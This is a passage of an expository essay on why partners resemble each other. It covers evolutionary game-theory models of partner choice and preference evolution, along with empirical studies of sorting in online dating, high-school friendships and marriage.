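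This fills a gap in the simpler account, which explains what happens once cooperators refuse to tolerate defectors but includes only two standards for them to choose from. Time plays the same role in both accounts. A short life leaves few rounds to benefit from a better partner, so neither trait is advantageous.

### When good partners make mistakes

A cooperator who leaves after a single defection will also leave good partners who defect by accident. Suppose each cooperator in the running game defects by accident once in 20 rounds on average. A cooperative pair then survives a round with probability 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81 and lasts only 5.3 rounds on average. Defectors earn more than cooperators whatever the mix of the two in the population, so cooperation disappears.

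Forgiving a first lapse raises the average length of a cooperative pair to about 8.4 rounds, but it also gives a defector nearly two rounds with each cooperator instead of one, and defectors still do better than cooperators at every mixture of the two. Fewer break-ups for outside reasons would help more. If these separated one pair in a hundred instead of one in ten, cooperative pairs would last about 9.4 rounds, even with accidents and players who leave after a first lapse, and about three-quarters of the population would cooperate.

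Simulations with more flexible strategies gave similar results. *Repeated prisoner's dilemma with errors and option to leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Boyd, 2025) studied all 162 strategies that choose whether to cooperate, defect or leave based only on the previous round. When partnerships rarely ended for outside reasons, the option to leave made cooperation substantially more common and more robust, even though players made mistakes. With moderate rates of error and experimentation, it also nearly eliminated the strategies that sustain cooperation between people who cannot leave, such as tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move.

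### Ties that weaken instead of breaking

People often see less of a disappointing acquaintance without breaking off contact. *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (Russell, Nugent and Bara, 2026) models a network in which the strength of each tie quickly adjusts to the average cooperation level of the two people it joins. People gradually imitate contacts who earn more. Without random experimentation, everyone ends up at the same level of cooperation. In simulations, this level is higher than in a fixed network where everyone is equally connected, but the difference is negligible until the benefit of cooperating reaches about three times its cost.

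A simple case shows where the factor of three comes from. Suppose someone has 100 contacts, half of them full cooperators and half full defectors. Ties have strength 1 between two cooperators, 1/2 between a cooperator and a defector, and 0 between two defectors. A cooperator then gains 50b and loses 75c, while a defector gains 25b and loses nothing. The cooperator does better only if b exceeds 3c.

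Russell and colleagues call this network assortative, but σ is negative in the simple case. Two-thirds of a cooperator's interactions are with cooperators, compared with all of a defector's, because defectors have no ties to each other. Cooperators gain because they have three times as many interactions as defectors, not because their partners are more likely to cooperate. The result is therefore evidence that losing contacts can discipline defectors, but it does not show that sorting does.

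### What the partners want

Leaving counts as a preference-based explanation because people would not sort if they did not care whom they played with. The preference is vertical, since everyone wants a cooperator. Izquierdo and colleagues prove that staying with cooperators and leaving defectors is at least as profitable as any other rule, for cooperators and defectors alike, whatever the mix of unpaired players. People who cared only about their own payoff would therefore follow this rule. Defectors end up with one another because cooperators do not stay with them.

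Selfish people could also cooperate. In the stable mixture where cooperative pairs last 10 rounds on average, always cooperating and always defecting both earn 4.61. A selfish person in an established pair could gain 2 by cheating once, but would lose an expected nine more rounds with that partner, each worth 0.39 more than the average payoff from starting again. The total loss of about 3.5 exceeds the gain, so the selfish person keeps cooperating. As with meritocratic matching, lasting partners may therefore behave alike without sharing values.

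Leaving bad partners also does not create the conditions under which Alger and Weibull's moral preferences evolve. A rare cooperator almost never finds another cooperator to stay with, so σ is zero when cooperators are rare, as it is with Bergstrom's imperfect labels.

Wanting a good partner is also not enough to produce sorting. In *Positive and negative selective assortment*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert study positive selective assortment, in which everyone sees the strategies of several candidates and picks one of their own type if they can. With two candidates and equal numbers of each type, cooperators play with a cooperator 75% of the time and defectors do so 25% of the time, almost the same as in the worked example of leaving. In the running game, the stable share of cooperators is 63% with two candidates and about 93% with ten. The share never reaches 100%, because a lone defector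 has only cooperators to pick from.

But this model requires defectors to pick other defectors, even when they could have had a cooperator and would earn 4 less by not choosing one. Suppose instead that everyone picks a cooperator if they can, and that the candidate cannot refuse or leave. Both types then have the same chance of getting a cooperator, so σ is zero and defectors earn more whatever the mix of types. Picking alone therefore produces sorting only if defectors also prefer their own type. When everyone prefers the same partners, sorting depends on people being able to refuse or leave a partner.

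## People want partners of their own kind

The most direct explanation of why partners are similar is that people prefer similar partners, but this doesn't explain why they have that preference. Someone who insists on their own kind turns down good partners of other kinds, so selection could well work against them. Several economists have therefore studied whether such a preference can last and what must accompany it.

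### When the tendency to sort can evolve

Alger and Weibull let preferences evolve but hold the index of assortativity, σ, fixed. In *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity*, Newton (2014) lets σ evolve too, since both genes and culture can influence how strongly people sort. Alger and Weibull's main result then fails. Behaviour becomes unstable if it is Pareto inefficient, meaning that some alternative would make everyone better off, or if it is not a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs.

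The running prisoner's dilemma example shows how each kind fails. When σ is 1/2, the moral residents cooperate two-thirds of the time and earn 4.56. Newcomers who always cooperate earn only 4.5 if they sort as strongly as everyone else. But if they meet only each other, they earn 5 and spread, however few they are. The same newcomers can invade any population that earns less than 5.

Now suppose that everyone cooperates and earns 5, but people still meet outsiders. A newcomer who defects and meets people at random earns almost 7. Mutual cooperation fails here because it is not a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, but it is inefficient, so no behaviour in this game is both efficient and a Nash equilibrium.

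Defectors can't exploit cooperators who match only with one another. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* describes Newton's result as showing that Kantian preferences can prevail if the people who hold them match only among themselves. But such a group may not stay closed. When there are no defectors, a cooperator who also accepts outsiders earns the same payoff of 5 as one who doesn't. The number of cooperators who accept outsiders can therefore grow until a defector arrives and exploits them.

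People often sort by things they can see, such as customs, language or origin. In Wu's *Labelling, homophily and preference evolution* (2019), these labels are imperfectly correlated with hidden preferences, and people tend to interact with others who share their label. Suppose that everyone in the running game meets only people with their own label, and that labels are right 90% of the time. The pairs are then the same as in Bergstrom's example of imperfect labels, even though everyone in that example wanted a partner with the "cooperator" label. σ is again 0.64 when the types are equally common and zero when cooperators are rare.

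Both models build the sorting into the matching rule. Neither lets people look at the available partners and decide whom they want.

### Choosing a partner and a plan

In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Ziwei Wang and Jiabin Wu, who also wrote the paper on labels, model people who choose partners based on their preferences. Members of a very large population form pairs and play a game in which both partners have the same options. In the basic version, everyone can see everyone else's preferences.

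Each pair agrees on what to do. The agreement can involve chance, as when partners toss a coin to decide who does the unpleasant job. Nobody can force a partner to keep the agreement, so both must want to keep it. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium for such cases. A shared device picks an action for each player, and each does best by following it if the other does too. For example, one partner may prefer concerts and the other football, but both would rather go together than alone. They can toss a coin, and once it has landed neither wants to go elsewhere. The toss gives both the same prospects without the risk of ending up apart, which they would face if they randomised separately.

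An outcome is stable if it meets two conditions:

1. Every pair plays a correlated equilibrium, given the partners' preferences.
2. No two people could form a new pair and play a correlated equilibrium that both strictly prefer to what they have now.

A small population may have no stable outcome. Suppose that Ann's favourite partner is Bea, Bea's is Cat, and Cat's is Ann, while all three rank Dot last. Whoever is paired with Dot can tempt someone away from the other pair, so no pairing is stable. Wang and Wu prove that a stable outcome always exists in their very large population.

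In the running example, a coin toss cannot help two selfish people, because each would defect whatever the result. Full altruists cooperate with one another and prefer a partner who cooperates, so any two altruists with selfish partners would leave them for each other. Altruists therefore pair with altruists in every stable outcome, even though they have no preference for altruists as such.

### Why selfishness and generosity can both fail

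Altruists are less safe when the best joint outcome is unequal. Wang and Wu use a game in which one partner can get 8 while the other gets 2, or both can get 3. We call the two actions giving and taking, and assume that two givers get 4 each, though any figure below 5 would work equally well.

| | Partner gives | Partner takes |
|---|---|---|
| Give | 4 | 2 |
| Take | 8 | 3 |

This is also a prisoner's dilemma, since a player gets more by taking, whatever the partner does. But unlike in the running game, a pair gets the highest total, 10, when one gives and the other takes. Partners who toss a coin for the two roles average 5 each.

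Selfish people cannot do this, because whoever lost the toss would take and get 3 rather than give and get 2. Two selfish people therefore earn 3 each.

Full altruists care only about the total, so they can toss the coin, and they do not mind always being the one who gives. An altruist who gives to a selfish partner is in a pair that produces 10, and no other partner would raise that total. Suppose there are 500 altruists and 500 selfish people, and 300 of the altruists give to selfish partners. The altruists average 3.2 and the selfish people 6, yet no altruist wants to change partners.

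Caring somewhat less about the partner does not solve the problem, because Wang and Wu show that every weight between 0 and 1 on the partner's payoff fails in some game. A person with a weight of 0.7 does well in both the running game and the new one. They cooperate with their own type in the running game, and in the new game they will give if they lose a coin toss but will not accept always giving. But suppose that mutual cooperation pays 5 each, mutual defection pays 4 each, and a lone defector gets 9 while the cooperator gets nothing. Facing a cooperator, this person values cooperation at 5 + 3.5 = 8.5 and defection at 9. Facing a defector, they value cooperation at 6.3 and defection at 6.8. Two such people therefore defect and earn 4 each instead of 5.

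The general condition is that, of the agreements two people of the same type can keep, the one with the highest combined utility must also have the highest combined material payoff. Otherwise, a type that pairs with itself and plays efficiently earns at least as much as the original type, and sometimes more.

### Two preferences that succeed

Let m be the highest total payoff a pair can produce, which is 10 in both games. Wang and Wu call an outcome efficient if it reaches this total. They identify two kinds of preference that succeed in every game when types are visible.

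A *morally constrained selfish* person has the utility function

u = own payoff, if the pair's total is m

u = 0, otherwise

A *parochial efficient* person has the utility function

u = the pair's total payoff, if the partner is of the same type

u = 0, otherwise

All material payoffs are positive in this set-up, so any outcome that counts is worth more than zero.

Morally constrained selfish people seek the best outcome for themselves, but only among efficient outcomes. In the give-and-take game, one who loses a coin toss gives, because giving yields 2 and taking yields 0. But a person who always has to give gets only 2, so they would rather toss coins with their own type and get an average of 5.

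No other type can earn more on average than people of this type. Two of them can always find an efficient agreement that both would keep. If they toss a coin for the roles, each can expect m/2. If some of them earned less, they would leave their partners for one another, so in a stable outcome they average at least m/2. Since no pair produces more than m, the average for the whole population is at most m/2. Every other type must therefore average m/2 or less.

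Parochial people also average 5, but for a different reason. They get no utility from an outsider, so any two of them with outside partners would leave and pair up. In every stable outcome, therefore, they match only with each other. They play efficiently together because they care about the total. One may get 8 and another 2, but both amounts go to people of the same type, so the type averages 5. Wang and Wu describe parochialism as selfishness at the level of the group.

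| Preference | What two of them do in the give-and-take game | Average payoff among themselves | Would they keep giving to an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Both take | 3 | No, they would take |
| Fully altruistic | One gives, one takes | 5 | Yes |
| Morally constrained selfish | Toss a coin for the roles | 5 | No, they would leave |
| Parochial efficient | One gives, one takes | 5 | No, they would leave |

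Full Kantians do worse than the last three types in this game. They give with probability 2/3 and average 4.33 each, because they sometimes both give or both take. Drawing lots for the roles would raise their average to 5, just as it would help the Kantians in Rubinstein's example.

Morally constrained selfish people do not insist on their own type. If altruists are willing to give to them, they will happily take 8. Only one of the two successful preferences, the parochial one, includes a taste for similar partners, so a preference can succeed without that taste when types are visible.

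### When preferences are hidden

People usually have to judge a potential partner's preferences from outward signs. In the second version of Wang and Wu's model, each person has a public label, and everyone knows what share of people with that label has each type of preference. A label contains whatever the public can infer about a person, including from past behavior. Frank treated people's signals as fixed, whereas in this model an outcome is stable only if the information in the labels would not lead anyone to change partners.

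Leaving a bad partner is harder when preferences are hidden, because a person who proposes a new partnership cannot be sure who will accept. The proposal has to work as an open invitation: "If you are of this type, join me, and we will each do the following." It counts as a reason to leave only if the people it is meant for would want to accept and keep to it even if other types with the same label also accepted and did as they pleased.

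This condition can trap morally constrained selfish people. Suppose 1,000 people play the give-and-take game, and 100 are morally constrained selfish people. The other 900 are tricksters, who want an efficient outcome with another trickster but prefer to take from anyone else.

| Label | Who carries it | What they do | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 morally constrained selfish people and 400 tricksters | Give to a partner labelled B | 2 |
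| B | 500 tricksters | Take from a partner labelled A | 8 |

The morally constrained selfish people all earn 2, while the tricksters average 5.33. If two of the constrained people could recognise each other, they would leave to pair up and toss coins, earning an average of 5. But four in five people with label A are tricksters, who might agree to pair up and then always take.

With tricksters joining in, a morally constrained selfish person who won the toss would have a 1/5 chance of a partner who gives, for an expected payoff of 1.6. If they lost, they would have to give, and would get 2. Accepting the invitation is therefore worth 1.8 on average, less than the 2 they already have, so they stay.

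This happens because their moral constraint makes them assign no value to an outcome in which both partners take. That outcome gives a material payoff of 3, so accepting the invitation would raise their average material payoff from 2 to 3, even with the tricksters present.

If parochial efficient people had these 100 places instead, they would leave. They currently get no utility, because their partners are outsiders. The invitation would give them a 1/5 chance of a partner they value at 10, for an expected utility of 2. Tricksters can't lower this by behaving badly, because a parochial person gets no utility from an outsider however the outsider behaves.

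Wang and Wu prove that morally constrained selfish people lose their advantage whenever the only efficient outcome is lopsided, as it is here. The result does not cover the running game, where the efficient outcome is mutual cooperation. Parochial efficient people keep their advantage in every game.

Some people have a milder taste for similar partners: they get extra utility from matching with their own type but still get some from outsiders. In the March 2025 version of *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, which used Nash equilibrium in place of correlated equilibrium, such people do well when types are visible, but when types are hidden they may stay in a bad match for fear of ending up with a worse outsider.

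### Sorting by label

The proof that parochial people succeed when types are hidden shows that matching must be perfectly assortative by label, meaning that anyone whose label includes parochial people has a partner with the same label. Suppose people with one label, 60% of whom are parochial, pair with people with another label, 30% of whom are parochial. A parochial person with the first label values their match at 3 at most, which is 30% of 10. Two such people could pair up instead and each expect at least 6, so this matching cannot be stable.

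Play must also be efficient within any label that includes parochial people, since otherwise those people would leave for an efficient agreement. The average payoff is therefore m/2, both across everyone with that label and among the parochial people who have it.

In the running game, these two results imply that parochial and selfish people never share a label in a stable outcome. If they did, everyone with that label would have to cooperate, and the selfish people would refuse. The labels therefore reveal who is selfish, and σ is 1.

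If full altruists replace the selfish people, there may be no sorting by type. Suppose that 500 parochial people and 500 altruists share one label, pair at random and always cooperate. A parochial person values this at 5, half of 10, and would rather be certain of meeting their own type. But altruists might accept any invitation a parochial person made, so the parochial person cannot count on more than 5. The outcome is therefore stable, everyone earns 5, and σ is zero. So when types are hidden, the theory guarantees that parochial people get partners who behave well, but those partners need not share their preferences.

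### Is the explanation circular?

Saying that people choose similar partners because they prefer them comes close to restating the fact. When types are visible, the sorting in Wang and Wu's model follows almost directly from the utility function, since people who get nothing from outsiders will leave them. The model's main contribution is to explain why people with this utility function survive, which depends on how they treat each other as well as on whom they choose.

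People who were parochial but otherwise selfish would also pair only with one another. In the running game, they would then defect and earn 3 each. The March 2025 version of *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* finds that when types are hidden, this preference is sure to be stable only if every Nash equilibrium of the game is efficient. Mutual defection is an inefficient Nash equilibrium of the running game, so the preference is not sure to be stable there.

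A preference for partners of the other type can also survive. Wang and Wu give an example with two types, each of which cares about the pair's total payoff when matched with the other type but is selfish when matched with its own. In the running game, a mixed pair cooperates and earns 5 each, while a like pair defects and earns 3 each. If the types are equally common, everyone pairs with the other type, so σ is −1 and everyone earns 5. No rare newcomer can earn more than that. If one type grows to 600 people out of 1,000, only 400 of them can find a partner of the other type, and the remaining 200 pair with each other. The larger type then averages 4.33 and the smaller one 5, which brings the numbers back into balance.

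Selection in this model therefore favours efficient play and is compatible with a taste for similar partners, a taste for different ones, or neither, so it cannot by itself explain why a taste for similarity should be common. *The Interplay of Cultural Intolerance and Action-Assortativity for the Emergence of Cooperation* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Wu, 2020) studies how homophily can emerge, along with cooperation, in a population with two cultural groups. Its model combines a tendency for people who act alike to meet, which does not depend on a taste for one's own culture, with cultural intolerance, which comes close to being such a taste.

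Explaining pairing by a parochial preference is less circular if the preference also predicts something other than who pairs with whom. It implies that people will give more weight to the joint payoff when they deal with their own type. To test this, Wang and Wu propose an experiment in which people discuss what they intend to do and form pairs by mutual consent. Once the pairs had settled, researchers would measure how much weight each person gave to the joint payoff with their current partner and with someone else. If people gave it more weight with their partner, that would fit parochialism. But they may also do so because they are grateful to their partner or have got to know them, so the experiment would need to separate these motives from the effect of similarity.

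### Ties and third parties

Wang and Wu call a type evolutionarily dominant if it never earns less on average than a competing type, whatever the shares of the two. This test is stricter than Alger and Weibull's in one respect, because it covers every mix of types rather than only rare newcomers, but it allows ties. In the running example, full altruists are also dominant when types are visible, because the efficient outcome gives both partners the same payoff. Parochial people and altruists then both earn 5, and neither replaces the other.

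Small penalties that the model leaves out could break such ties. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* penalizes more complex strategies. If the same penalty applied here, altruists might have an edge over parochial people, who have to track each partner's type as well as what both partners do.

Dominance also compares only two types at a time. Suppose the give-and-take game has 500 altruists, 500 morally constrained selfish people and 500 parochial people. If 100 altruists give to morally constrained selfish partners and everyone else pairs with their own type, the average payoffs are 4.4 for altruists, 5.6 for morally constrained selfish people and 5 for parochial people. Parochial people earn more than the altruists but less than the people who exploit the altruists. A parochial person could have earned the same 8 that an exploiter gets from an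 altruist, but would not accept an outsider, so parochial people miss out on this gain as long as there are altruists to exploit.

### How parochial people find one another

The model assumes that people who would gain by pairing up can find each other without difficulty, provided that they make up some positive share of the population, even one in a million. This assumption lets a rare parochial type sort completely. In contrast, σ is zero for rare cooperators when labels are imperfect or when cooperators' only option is to leave bad partners, because they hardly ever find one another.

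Suppose instead that parochial newcomers in the running game look for each other among selfish residents, who earn 3, and that each meeting lowers a newcomer's payoff by 0.01. If newcomers make up 1% of the population, a search takes 100 meetings on average and lowers their payoff by 1, to 4. At 0.5%, the search lowers it by 2, and they earn the same as the residents. Below that, holding out for their own kind lowers their material payoff. They would still hold out, because they value a partner of their own type at 10 and an outsider at nothing. They would give up only if they fell below 0.1% of the population, where the average search lowers their payoff by 10.

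If partnerships lasted ten rounds, a successful search would yield 20 more than defecting with residents, and searching would be worthwhile once newcomers exceeded 0.05% of the population. Lasting partnerships therefore make a preference for one's own kind easier to sustain, just as they help sustain the habit of leaving bad partners.

The March 2025 version of *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* acknowledges that real searches involve frictions, and that a population in which people keep changing partners might never reach a stable outcome. Wang and Wu suggest informally that hidden types could be revealed if parochial people repeatedly leave bad partners and others can see who leaves and how they then behave. The public would then learn about their preferences, and the labels would become more precise. But Wang and Wu do not model this process step by step. People in the model also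 compare only the present payoffs of two partnerships, so a selfish person would not cooperate today to keep a good label for tomorrow, although selfish people have good reason to do so when partnerships last.

### Preferences about who the partner is

In most models in this literature, people care only about what the two players do. A parochial person also cares about who the partner is, and values mutual cooperation at 10 with one partner and at 0 with another. Economists use the term "plastic" for preferences that depend on the partner's type.

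A parochial person wants a partner with the same utility function, but people in real life react to an accent, a religion or a style of dress. If parochial people simply wanted partners with a particular accent, a defector who had that accent could earn a payoff of 7 from each of them. Wang and Wu avoid this by making the taste depend on a partner's preferences and assuming that everyone correctly understands what each label implies. Their result therefore supports a taste for people who share one's values more than a taste for people who look or sound like oneself.

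Preferences of this kind can succeed even when nobody chooses a partner. As Wang and Wu report, the economists Florian Herold and Christoph Kuzmics showed in 2009 that types that treat different partners differently can be stable under random matching if preferences are visible or nearly so. In the running game, suppose that 1% of people cooperate with their own type and defect against everyone else, while the rest always defect. Under random matching, the discriminating type averages 3.02 and the others average 3. If people could choose their partners, the discriminating type would earn 5, and its advantage would grow from 0.02 to 2.

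In *The Evolutionary Success of Moral Universalism vs Moral Particularism* (2026), Michelle Avataneo compares universalists, who hold themselves to the same standards with everyone, with particularists, who give some people special treatment. According to Wang and Wu, Avataneo finds that selection favours universalism when people are unlikely to interact with the same partner again, and particularism when they are likely to. An earlier paper by Avataneo, Norman and Persico, *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, assumes that people are matched at random and can see each other's types. It represents five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) as changes to the payoffs of a simple game. They find that all five are evolutionarily stable, though fewer than five would be enough to describe the preferences that can last.

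Avataneo's condition concerns how long people stay with a partner, and Wang and Wu's concerns whether they can choose one. The two often go together, since people tend to keep partners they have chosen, as with friends or business associates. But in a market where people freely pick a new trading partner each day, universalists have the advantage under Avataneo's result, while a parochial efficient type in Wang and Wu's model would still earn at least as much as any single rival. In a workplace that assigns people to permanent teams, particularism could be an advantage even though nobody chose their colleagues.

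## Choice or opportunity: what data on real matches show

The models so far use preferences to predict who ends up with whom. Researchers who study real couples and friends have to infer preferences from matches, but they can't tell from the matches alone why they formed.

In the duos of singers and pianists, the best play together and the weakest play together. A shared ranking could produce this pattern, and so could a taste for partners of one's own standard. A music school that groups students by ability could also produce it, even if nobody cared whom they played with. When several causes would produce the same data, the data cannot show which one did. Economists call this an identification problem, and Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010) point out in *What Makes You Click?* that marriage records have it.

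Mixing the classes would change which musicians form duos if they paired up only because of who met in class, but not if they paired up because of their preferences and could still find one another.

Researchers can't separate the causes just by knowing who is with whom. Offers such as Zoe's to Ada help if researchers also know whom else Zoe could have asked. Asking people what they want is simpler, but they may not act on their answers. On the dating site that Hitsch and colleagues studied, men's stated preferences for a partner of their own race agreed with their choices, while women's did not.

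### Who writes to whom

*Matching and Sorting in Online Dating* (Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely, 2010) used records from an online dating site to compare the partners people wanted with the partners they got. It followed 3,004 men and 2,783 women in Boston and San Diego for three and a half months in 2003. The records included every profile a user opened, whether or not the user wrote to that person. Men wrote to 12.7% of the women whose profiles they viewed, and women wrote to 8.2% of the men.

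The researchers assumed that users write to anyone whose appeal exceeds their personal minimum. In their model, a potential partner's appeal depends on the partner's own traits (vertical preferences), on how these differ from the user's traits (horizontal preferences), and on a random term for everything the researchers could not observe.

Users at every level of attractiveness were more likely to write to people with better-rated photos, even though 71% of men's first messages and 56% of women's got no reply. If fear of rejection had kept less attractive users from writing to more attractive people, they would have seemed to prefer less attractive partners. Taking the chance of a reply into account hardly changed the estimates of users' preferences.

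The users had preferences of both kinds. Nearly everyone wanted a good-looking partner, and both sexes valued income, women about twice as much as men. People also favoured partners of a similar age and education and of the same race and religion. Parents preferred other parents, while people without children tended to avoid them.

Hitsch and colleagues then used these preferences in Gale and Shapley's procedure to predict who would pair up. They compared the predictions with the pairs who exchanged contact details or wrote something like "let's meet". The predicted correlation between partners' ages was 0.70, the same as the actual correlation. For education, the predicted correlation was 0.15 and the actual one was 0.12. For looks, the predicted correlation was 0.16 and the actual one was 0.31. This was a real test because the researchers had estimated preferences from first messages alone,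 and only 4.3% of men's first messages led to a match.

They also reweighted the users to resemble the general population and predicted who would marry whom. The table compares these predictions with married couples in the same two cities, except that the actual figures for looks come from studies of other couples.

| Correlation between partners in | Actual couples | Predicted | Predicted without the random term | Predicted without a taste for similarity |
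|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Education | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Income | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Looks | 0.34 to 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.03 |

The share of educational sorting that comes from preferences depends on what the random term represents. If it represents tastes the researchers could not observe, preferences produce a correlation of only 0.19, and much of the rest may come from people meeting at school or work. If it represents careless choices that users later correct, it should be left out, and preferences then produce almost all of the actual correlation. Hitsch and colleagues could not tell which interpretation is right. The predictions without the random term are also based on far fewer couples, because most simulated people stayed single.

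The last column suggests that people end up with similar partners mainly because they prefer them, which counts against the idea that everyone competes for the same people. But the researchers estimated a model that included the taste for similarity and then removed it. They did not estimate a new model with vertical preferences alone. Weak correlations in single traits also don't rule out a shared ranking of overall appeal.

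The result for race was clearer. In the two cities, 72% of married Black men had a Black wife. The model predicted 43% with the random term and 87% without it. When the researchers removed preferences about race, the prediction fell to 9%, not far above the roughly 6% of women who were Black. This suggests that racial sorting would persist even if everyone could easily meet everyone else.

### What the number of friends reveals

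Schools don't record who offers friendship to whom, so *Identifying the roles of race-based choice and chance in high school friendship* (Currarini, Jackson and Pin, 2010) uses a 1994–95 survey of friendships in 84 American high schools to separate preferences from opportunities.

They treat making friends as a party that students leave when another friend is no longer worth the time. A student with s friends of their own race and d friends of other races gets a benefit of

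(s + γd)^α

and pays a cost c per friend. If γ is 1, race makes no difference to the value of a friend. If γ is 0.5, a friend of another race is worth half as much as one of the student's own. α is below 1, so each further friend adds less than the last. If a share q of the people a student meets are of the student's own race, the number of friends at which the student stops is proportional to

[γ + (1 − γ)q]^(α/(1 − α))

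When γ is 1, the expression in brackets is always 1, so the number of friends doesn't depend on whom the student meets. When γ is lower, students who mostly meet their own race stay longer and make more friends. Researchers can therefore estimate the preference from how the number of friends changes with the racial mix. With the estimated α of 0.55, raising q from 20% to 80% would give a student with γ = 0.9 about 8% more friends and one with γ = 0.55 about 54% more.

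The bias in meetings is the part of q that a group's share of the people at the party does not explain.

| Students | Value of a friend of another race, compared with one of their own | Share of own race among people met, if half the people at the party are of that race |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 90% | 91% |
| Black | 55% | 91% |
| Hispanic | 65% | 76% |
| White | 75% | 50% |

Asian and Black students are about equally likely to meet students of their own race, but their preferences differ widely. White students prefer friends of their own race but show no bias in whom they meet. A school that looked only at friendships could easily misjudge what it would take to integrate each group.

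Preferences may also explain some of the bias in meetings. Currarini and colleagues count joining a club whose members are mostly of one's own race as part of that bias, although students choose their clubs. The bias was larger in schools with more than 1,000 students, which tend to offer more clubs and to separate students more by ability. The model also leaves out refusals. *Strong and weak tie homophily in adolescent friendship networks* notes that majority groups often exclude minority students from their social circles. If students of other races turned a student away, that student would have few friends among them, and in the model this would count as a lack of meetings.

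Race can also limit sorting on other traits. *Friendship Formation by Race and Abilities* finds that students tend to befriend others with similar grades, but this tendency is much weaker across racial lines. Black students with unusually high grades lose friends of their own race without gaining high-achieving friends of other races. Their friends may therefore resemble them less in ability than these students would like.

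### What break-ups reveal

How long relationships last can also help distinguish choice from opportunity. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 new couples have the same level of education. If 30% of both the similar and the mixed couples separate within a year, a similar education does not seem to make a relationship more valuable, so similar couples are probably common because similar people meet more easily. If 20% of the similar couples and 50% of the mixed ones separate, the partners appear to value similarity.

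In *Assessing racial and educational segmentation in large marriage markets*, Ciscato (2024) applied this reasoning to a survey that followed American adults from 2009 to 2014. The survey covered couples who did not yet live together, whose behaviour is especially informative because a shared home or children later give partners new reasons to stay. Ciscato estimated the gains from each kind of match and how hard it is to meet each kind of partner, then calculated who would pair up if meeting were equally easy for everyone.

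| Couples who share | Actual share | Share without meeting costs | Share under random matching | Actual σ | σ without meeting costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 88.2% | 55.5% | 53.3% | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Education | 49.2% | 40.8% | 33.5% | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The last two columns convert Ciscato's percentages into the index of assortativity with Bergstrom's formula, assuming σ is the same for every group. Meeting costs account for about 94% of the racial sorting beyond chance and about half of the educational sorting.

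The result for race conflicts with the evidence from online dating. One possible reason is that a message shows whom someone is willing to approach, while a break-up shows how a relationship turned out. Someone who never writes to people of another race might be just as happy in a relationship with one of them as with anyone else. Ciscato's model counts anything that stops couples from forming without making existing couples less stable as a meeting cost, which could include prejudice at first sight. People who form mixed couples may also care less about race than those who don't. The model allows for lasting differences in how well couples suit each other, but the stability of mixed couples is still weak evidence about the preferences of people who would never enter one.

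Some studies avoid the problem by using situations in which something other than preference decides who meets. Ciscato describes a study by Kirkebøen and colleagues that compared similar applicants whom Norway's university admissions system had sent to different institutions. Whom they married depended largely on whom they could meet on campus. In Denmark, Nielsen and Svarer found that the closeness of educational institutions to one another could account for about half of the sorting by education. *Short-term and long-term effects of a social network intervention on friendships* reviews experiments since the 1950s that randomly assigned students to seats or rooms and found strong effects on who became friends. These studies show that opportunity matters, but they don't rule out an effect of preferences.

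*The mechanism of assortative mating for educational attainment*, a study of twins and their spouses, divides spouses' similarity in another way, into pairing on education itself and shared social background. In Finland, the correlation between spouses' education was 0.51, with 0.35 from pairing on education itself and 0.16 from shared social background. In the Netherlands, the correlation was 0.45, with 0.30 from pairing on education itself and 0.15 from shared social background. Pairing on education itself is not necessarily a matter of taste, because two people who meet because both went to university have paired on education even if neither cares about it.

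### More than one preference can fit

In *Marriage Market Sorting in the U.S.*, Cheremukhin, Restrepo-Echavarria and Tutino (2024) find almost no change in sorting or in estimated preferences between 2008 and 2021, even though the share of married couples who met online rose from 20% in 2008 to nearly 50% in 2017. They conclude that people strongly prefer their own race, moderately prefer a similar age and education, and largely agree on how to rank partners by income and skill. If racial sorting came mainly from a lack of meetings, online dating should have weakened it. But sorting could also have stayed the same because people use dating sites to find the kind of partner they would have met anyway.

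Cheremukhin and colleagues draw these conclusions from records of who married whom, which cannot identify preferences without further assumptions. Their model assumes that people can examine only a limited number of potential partners. If everyone wants the same few people, competition makes them spread their efforts more widely, which produces many mixed couples. Strong sorting in this model therefore suggests that people prefer partners like themselves. In Gale and Shapley's model, where learning about potential partners takes no effort, sorting is perfect when everyone ranks partners the same way. The same marriage records can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about preferences, depending on how people are assumed to search.

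Records of offers don't entirely remove the ambiguity. Suppose one woman values each year of a man's education at 1. Another compares him with herself, gaining 1 for each year he has more than she does and losing 1 for each year he has less. The second woman seems to care about her own education, but her utility function differs from the first woman's only by a constant, her own years of education. If her minimum standard is lower by the same amount, she would write to exactly the same men.

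Hitsch and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to measure differences between partners in simple units. They solved it by squaring the differences, so a four-year gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-year gap. A second method without squaring gave similar results. An estimated preference would explain people's choices if the model's other assumptions are right, but a different preference may explain the same choices.

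Opportunity can also shape preferences. *Short-term and long-term effects of a social network intervention on friendships* reviews an experiment in which people brought together by chance were more likely to find each other attractive. Someone raised among people like themselves may come to prefer them for this reason. Researchers who later recorded that person's choices would find a real preference, but one that began with a lack of other people to meet.

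### Inheriting a trait and a taste for it

People can also choose similar partners without caring about similarity. *Assortative Mating Is a Natural Consequence of Heritable Variation in Preferences* (Harper and Zietsch, 2025) describes how this can happen. If a woman who likes tall men has a child with one, the child tends to inherit both his height and her preference for tall partners. After enough generations, tall people tend to like tall partners.

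Suppose, for example, that people are tall or short and prefer tall or short partners, with all four combinations equally common. Everyone finds a partner whose height they like and who likes theirs. Tall people who like tall partners then pair with one another, as do short people who like short partners. Tall people who like short partners pair with short people who like tall ones. Each child inherits its height from one parent at random and, separately, its preference from one parent at random.

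| Generation | People who prefer their own height | Correlation between partners' heights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.50 |
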